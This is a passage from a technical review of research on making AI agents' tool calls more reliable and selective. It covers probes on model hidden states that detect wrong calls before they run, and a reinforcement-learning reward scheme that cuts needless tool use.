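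A harness can also read the hidden state after the model writes a call but before the call runs. That would be most useful for actions that can't be undone, such as a payment. An early study by Healy and colleagues (2026) used last-layer probes to detect wrong tool choices in three models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* extended this work to 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 750 requests from BFCL. It used a separate linear probe for every fifth layer, applied at the last token of the finished call.

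Ordinary code can easily catch some faults, such as an invented tool name or text in place of a number, but not an argument with the right type and the wrong value. Such errors occurred in 3% to 9% of most models' calls. For most of the models that got more than 80% of their calls right, the probes detected errors of all kinds with an AUROC above 0.80, and middle to late layers worked best. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion.

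The probes still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes in the later layers of the largest models also flagged about 34% of the correct ones. For the smaller models, that share was 50% to 60%. Even at the 34% rate, if 100 calls in 1,000 were wrong, the harness would stop 90 of them along with 306 correct calls, so fewer than one in four of the stopped calls would be wrong.

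The programming language of the tools may explain part of the probes' AUROC. Qwen3-8B got about 96% of the Python calls right but about 61% of the Java and JavaScript calls. Given these figures, a rule that flagged every Java and JavaScript call and no Python calls would have an AUROC of about 0.78. The probes probably do better than this rule, but the study doesn't report their scores within each language.

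The same problem affects the test on new kinds of error. The researchers trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax, then tested them on needless calls, invented names and wrong types. Many probes kept an AUROC above 0.75, which the researchers take as evidence of a general representation of correctness. But if both groups of errors are more common in Java and JavaScript, a probe that had mainly learned to recognise the programming language would also transfer to the new errors.

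### What deployment requires

All of these probes need access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. Open-weight models can also be difficult to probe, because fast serving software may not expose most of the layers. vLLM, a widely used server for open-weight models, exposed only the last layer at the time of the 18-model study. The researchers generated the calls with vLLM, then ran the finished text through a slower copy of each model to collect the other hidden states. A live agent would need either that extra pass on each request or a modified server.

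The When2Tool probe performed almost as well when it used only the last layer. But the need estimator of Wu, Lee and colleagues, which also reads only that layer, was barely better than chance for Mistral on the entity task. An operator therefore can't assume that one layer will be enough for a new model.

Every new model also needs new labels. To make them, Sun and colleagues collected 900 unaided answers per model for their probe, and Cheng and colleagues collected 40,000 for their arithmetic set. MeCo's gating rule needs labelled queries too. Labelling is easy when a question has an exact answer, but real requests often have none. Wu, Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge open-ended answers. Three people checked 100 of its judgments, but two of them agreed with nearly every one, and the researchers treat this as only a limited check.

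### Training the model to be selective

Reinforcement learning can train the model itself to use tools selectively, which removes the need for a probe. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained Metis, a model that answers questions about images and can run code or search for text and images. They started from GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

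The obvious way to discourage needless calls is to add an efficiency bonus to the reward for a correct answer:

R = R_accuracy + α × R_tool

If α is large, a wrong answer with no calls can earn as much reward as a correct answer with many calls. If α is small, differences in accuracy outweigh the bonus when GRPO divides the rewards by their spread within the group. Yan and colleagues therefore compute two separate scores, one comparing accuracy over the whole group and the other comparing only the correct responses. The second score uses a reward of 1/(T + 1) for T tool calls.

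Suppose the model samples four responses and two are correct, one with no calls and one with three. Their efficiency rewards are 1 and 0.25. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so the response without calls gets an efficiency score of +1 and the other gets −1. The two wrong responses get 0, however few calls they made. If fewer than two responses are correct, no response gets an efficiency score, so training focuses on accuracy until the model can solve the task.

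Their argument against the single reward is weaker than they suggest. If every response in a group is correct and well formatted, accuracy doesn't vary, and dividing by the spread cancels α, so even a tiny bonus has its full effect. This is most likely to happen on easy questions, where needless calls are most common. The separate scores should matter more on questions the model gets right only some of the time. But they are also risky there, because they favour a lucky guess over a correct answer that used a tool.

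Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with standard GRPO to 2% with their method, while accuracy rose. The 2% rate implies that nearly all the questions could be answered from the image and the model's own knowledge. A model that never called a tool would look almost as selective on these questions, so a better test would mix questions that need tools with questions that don't.

This training takes far more computation than a probe and fixes the balance between accuracy and the number of calls in the weights. An operator of Probe&Prefill can change τ whenever the price of a search changes. But a trained model runs on any server, and because the training rewards final answers, it can account for whether a tool helps, which a need probe can't do.
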